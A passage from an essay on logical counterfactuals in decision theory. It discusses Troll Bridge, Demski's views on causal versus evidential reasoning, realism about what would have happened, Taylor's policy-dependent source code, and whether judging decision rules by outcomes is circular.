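Some people deny that a solution must assign values to impossible actions. Another commenter on Taylor's post calls a decision with only one possible action trivial. On this view, we can get a real decision problem by erasing information until several actions are consistent with what remains. This avoids contradictions, but the result depends on what we erase. Suppose two identical machines both defect. If we erase only what their program returns, the alternative is that both cooperate. If we also erase the fact that they run the same program, one can cooperate while the other defects.

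People also disagree about the cases they use to test a rule. Everyone Ahmed asked about his bet on the past rejected the option CDT recommends. Schwarz leans towards that option, though he has no strong intuition about the case. But he shares Ahmed's intuition about the bet on the laws, and regards that case as the real challenge to CDT.

A more serious conflict comes from Demski's further requirement, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, that an agent's counterfactual expectations equal its conditional ones, as they do in EDT. Demski argues that if they differ, a bookmaker can make a *Dutch book* against the agent, which is a set of bets that the agent will accept although together they guarantee a loss. They differ, for example, in the small Newcomb problem with *p* at a half, where taking both boxes is worth 6 under the causal hypothesis but conditioning on taking both gives 1. But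 an agent that works out its counterfactuals by conditioning refuses to cross Troll Bridge, because a proof that crossing leads to disaster fixes its conditional expectation.

His suggestion is to keep the two equal in reality but calculate them separately, so that they can come apart inside a supposition. At Troll Bridge, this would work as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. The conditional value of crossing then falls to −10.
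2. The counterfactual value does not come from the proof, so it can stay at 10. The agent crosses because crossing looks good.
3. That is a sound reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent receives 10.
4. The argument can therefore no longer show that the statement would be true if it were provable, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.
5. Without the proof, the conditional value can be 10 as well. The two values agree, and the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

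One could have the troll blow up the bridge whenever the two values differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide by conditioning. Agents that decide by conditioning never cross, so no agent could cross safely, and staying would not be a mistake.

In this example the two values happen to match. Demski wants further constraints that would make them converge as the agent gains experience, without forcing them to agree inside every supposition, but he had not yet constructed such a rule. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he says he had at times argued strongly that causal and evidential reasoning should coincide, because he was not confident in any other coherent framework. He attributed this more to a lack of other proposals than to an abundance of bad ones. He no longer endorses that post's direction, though he stands by most of its observations.

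The table compares the main methods with the requirements that come from their failures. It leaves out Demski's additional requirement, which causal decision theorists would reject.

| Method | Finds the agent, its copies and its options | Values actions provably not taken | Gives the taken action its real outcome | Avoids explosion | Resists self-confirming errors | Same verdict for equivalent descriptions |
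|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Copies only, through correlations | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, where defined |
| Causal intervention | No | Yes | If the graph is right | Yes | If the graph is right | Depends on the graph |
| Proof search with the chicken rule | Copies only, by proof | Only for an agent that follows the rule | Yes | Only for an agent that follows the rule | Not at Troll Bridge | Yes, with a halting oracle |
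| Functional decision theory | No | Yes | If the graph is right | Needs a limit on how far a change spreads | If the graph is right | Unsettled |
| Learning from repeated trials | No | No, it tests them | On average, in the long run | Yes | If the problem repeats | Depends on what counts as a repeat |
| Replacing the agent's program | No | Yes | Not if the world rewards code | Yes | Yes | Depends on what gets replaced |

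The methods that handle untaken actions best are given a graph or a gap from outside, so someone else has to do the task in the first column. Infra-Bayesian physicalism tries to do that task from the agent's own beliefs, but it needs the agent to be uncertain about its own behaviour. A rule could also meet every requirement in the table without settling whether to take one box or two.

### Are there facts about what would have happened?

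*Realists* about counterfactuals think there are facts about what would have happened, and that a rule is correct if it matches them. So if two rules meet all the requirements and still disagree, realists hold that at most one is right.

In the discussion of *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests a test for this view, which is that a real counterfactual can be true or false whether or not its "if" part holds. He applies it to Counterfactual Mugging after the coin has landed heads but before Omega reveals whether you get the money. A realist thinks there is a fact about what you would have done on tails, which Omega can get right or wrong, while a non-realist thinks there is only a fact about how Omega calculates it. The material conditional "if tails, you pay" fails the test because it is true as soon as the coin lands heads, and a probability conditional on tails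 fails because it is then undefined. But if we describe you as a function from observations to actions, its value for tails can still be "pay" or "refuse". Demski concludes that describing an agent as a function already assumes realism. Taylor disagrees, since what a program returns for a given input is an ordinary logical fact, even if nobody ever supplies that input.

Some philosophers look for the facts in physics. Gallow's theory, according to *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, assumes that the world contains relations of causal influence. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, evaluates a counterfactual by "rewinding" the universe to a time when the "if" part had a reasonable probability, then considering how likely the "then" part was given the "if" part. She takes these probabilities from science. In a deterministic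 universe, though, a complete description gives an untaken action zero probability at every time, so the probabilities would have to come from a less detailed description.

*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* discusses an example that makes causal facts look less like physical facts. An engineer who connects a resistor to a current source will say that the current causes the voltage across it. If she connects the same resistor to a voltage source, she might say that the voltage causes the current. One can answer that causal claims describe how a system would respond if we intervened on it, and that the two circuits respond differently. This answer works for a circuit because someone outside it can turn a dial, but nobody is outside the universe to intervene on the agent.

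Realism still has confident defenders. *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, calls the rival theories wrong. A commenter replied with a list of researchers who regard the matter as unsolved, including Wei Dai, Garrabrant and Demski. An AI model compiled the list, partly from statements made in 2017 and 2023, so it is weak evidence of what these researchers think now.

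### Doing without the facts

Taylor's post begins with a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken Y, but a world in which A outputs Y contains a contradiction. Taylor doubts that anyone will ever give a good account of such worlds and offers two ways to do without them.

The first is *counterfactual non-realism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. While the robot is undecided, it can use material conditionals to infer what follows from each action, then take the action with the best guaranteed result. Once it has worked out what it did, the conditionals about the other actions are vacuously true and no longer useful.

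Taylor sees that this makes it hard for one agent to judge another. An agent that has done more thinking can rule out actions that the other still considers possible, so the two give the conditionals different values. The theorist with unlimited computing power is the extreme case, because she has worked out the agent's action before she judges it. If non-realism is right, her question about the best action has no answer for her, and only the undecided agent can ask it. The undecided agent still faces spurious proofs, and Taylor thinks it would probably need the chicken rule, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem.

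A more radical view is that agents' decisions do not affect which world they live in, but only reveal it. We can list the possible worlds and how well the agent does in each, but this is not a way of making decisions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the list has four worlds, worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the machine on the left. The list is correct and needs no counterfactuals. But if both machines defect, we still have to decide whether to compare their world with the one where both cooperate or the one where only the left machine cooperates.

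Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals, and that a problem only seems to have them because of how people write it down. They answer that calling counterfactuals subjective, or inventions of the agent, does not remove the mystery, because intelligent agents in the real world do something that lets them make decisions. If every agent invents its own counterfactuals, we still need to explain why people's counterfactuals lead them to take the ten, while a proof-searching agent's can lead it to take the five.

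### A different choice, a different program

Taylor came to prefer her second alternative, *policy-dependent source code*. The same code can't produce two different policies. So if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would have seen B when it looked. It was a mistake to ask what would have happened if the robot had seen code A and then taken Y, because that question requires a contradictory world. Spurious proofs also stop being a problem, since a proof that code A takes the five does not apply to an agent whose code is B.

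In return, Taylor gives up the assumption that what an agent sees depends only on what it did earlier. Instead, the code the robot sees depends on its whole policy, including what it does after seeing the code.

Demski objected that this only pushes the difficulty further back, because different code would contradict the facts about the people who wrote it. Taylor accepted that those facts would be different too. The changes would go back in time to, for example, different initial conditions, laws or random events.

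Demski also objects that the resulting worlds may be too strange to learn from. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which always pays 10, and right, which pays 5. To value going right, it has to imagine a universe whose history produced a program that goes right despite all this experience. In such a universe, going right might pay 100. Demski imagines a series of programs with built-in exceptions, where the *N*th goes right if it has played at least *N* rounds and has gone right in at most 1/*N* of them. Suppose that one in ten of the worlds that produce such programs is far better than the real one. By around *N* = 10, one of the programs is in one of these better worlds. Whenever the agent's share of right turns falls to a tenth, it is tempted to copy that program, so it never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admits that his account of the agent's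 reasoning is loose.

Taylor replied that the alternative is stranger, because it is hard to imagine that a perfect optimiser's unmodified code would go right when going left is obviously better. She argued that an agent that goes right is more plausibly not a perfect optimiser, and that it should expect to discover this about its code. She compared the case to the smoking lesion and expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT. Demski then found the idea more plausible, but still expected it to fail because of his objection.

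A commenter suggested keeping the imagined world close to ours by using code identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as a version of her proposal that changes the code as little as possible. She also noted that adding special cases is a "stupid" way for a program to reach a decision, and a troll could punish it. The suggestion doesn't settle the twin dilemma, because both machines have the exception if it was in the code before the copying, but only one does if someone added it afterwards. Taylor doesn't claim to have a finished theory, but she argues that hers is worth working on because, unlike a theory of contradictory worlds, it has no known obstacle in principle.

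### Is the standard circular?

Chris Leong argues that the usual defence of a rule, that agents who follow it do well, relies on what it is supposed to justify. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, he argues that counterfactuals are part of our map of the world, and that we construct them because they are useful, in a way shaped by evolution. In the later post that offered the prize, he argues that they make sense only from within a counterfactual way of thinking. He doubts that we can talk about a method "working well" without counterfactuals, because an agent has done well only if it did better than it would have done otherwise.

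The charge is fair, because two-boxers in Newcomb's problem use their own counterfactuals to explain why one-boxers' greater wealth doesn't count against two-boxing.

Causation does not provide an independent check on counterfactuals. According to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in 2025, much of the literature on causation starts from the idea that causes can be analysed in terms of counterfactuals. Philosophers now generally agree that the simple version of this analysis needs refinement, and a newer wave of analyses uses causal models. But causal decision theorists use the same kind of model to work out their counterfactuals.

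Science may not provide one either. In the discussion of Leong's post, Taylor points out that two theories disagree only if there is some possible situation in which they disagree. If one theory implies that all swans are white and the other that a certain lake has black ones, somebody has to choose to look at the lake to test them. Leong took this as more evidence that counterfactuals are too basic to explain in other terms. Taylor added that agents in a deterministic universe can still test theories by setting up several situations, but they have to assume the situations are alike.

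Another commenter saw no deep problem and described counterfactual reasoning as a class of operations on the brain's model of the world. These operations relate to reality only to the extent that the model does. If an image classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, we look for the cause in its training and don't expect to learn about the nature of classification. The commenter would treat a bad answer to Newcomb's problem the same way. This view could explain, without circularity, how people come to think as they do. It is less helpful to the theorist, whose model of the universe is perfect, because intervening on the agent's action and intervening on its function are both operations on that model and give different answers.

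tailcalled's *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, the post that won Leong's prize, tries to escape the circle by appealing to evolution. It holds that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution involves many organisms with slightly different DNA, and the causal structure of the world directly affects which of them survive. In a causal universe, selecting agents for achieving certain results therefore favours those that reason causally. This avoids part of the circle, because natural selection works on organisms that really lived and doesn't depend on facts about what any of them would have done otherwise. But it only compares organisms across many similar cases, and a method that worked for our ancestors may work badly for perfect copies and predictors, which they never met.

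Even if the standard is circular, it excludes some rules. An agent using CDT's counterfactuals would conclude that it should rewrite itself before someone copies it, so it can find fault with CDT by using CDT. Demski expects the same of any agent whose counterfactuals favour taking both boxes and who may face Newcomblike problems later. He also suggests that people could occasionally tell an AI system when its expectations about an untaken action look very wrong, since it could never discover this by acting. That would help with the choice between the two bills, but in the twin dilemma the people giving feedback would disagree with one another.

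Passing one's own test proves much less than failing it. Consider a rule that assigns the action an agent takes its real outcome and every other action minus a million. By this rule, every agent in an ordinary problem has chosen well and has no reason to change. The rule values every action and never contradicts what happens. We reject it because its low values are self-confirming errors, but to call them errors we need some other source for what those actions would have yielded. A realist can answer that taking the ten would have yielded 10. Someone who thinks that agents invent their counterfactuals could point instead to a neighbour who took the ten and got 10, but this counts against the rule only if the first agent would have got the same.
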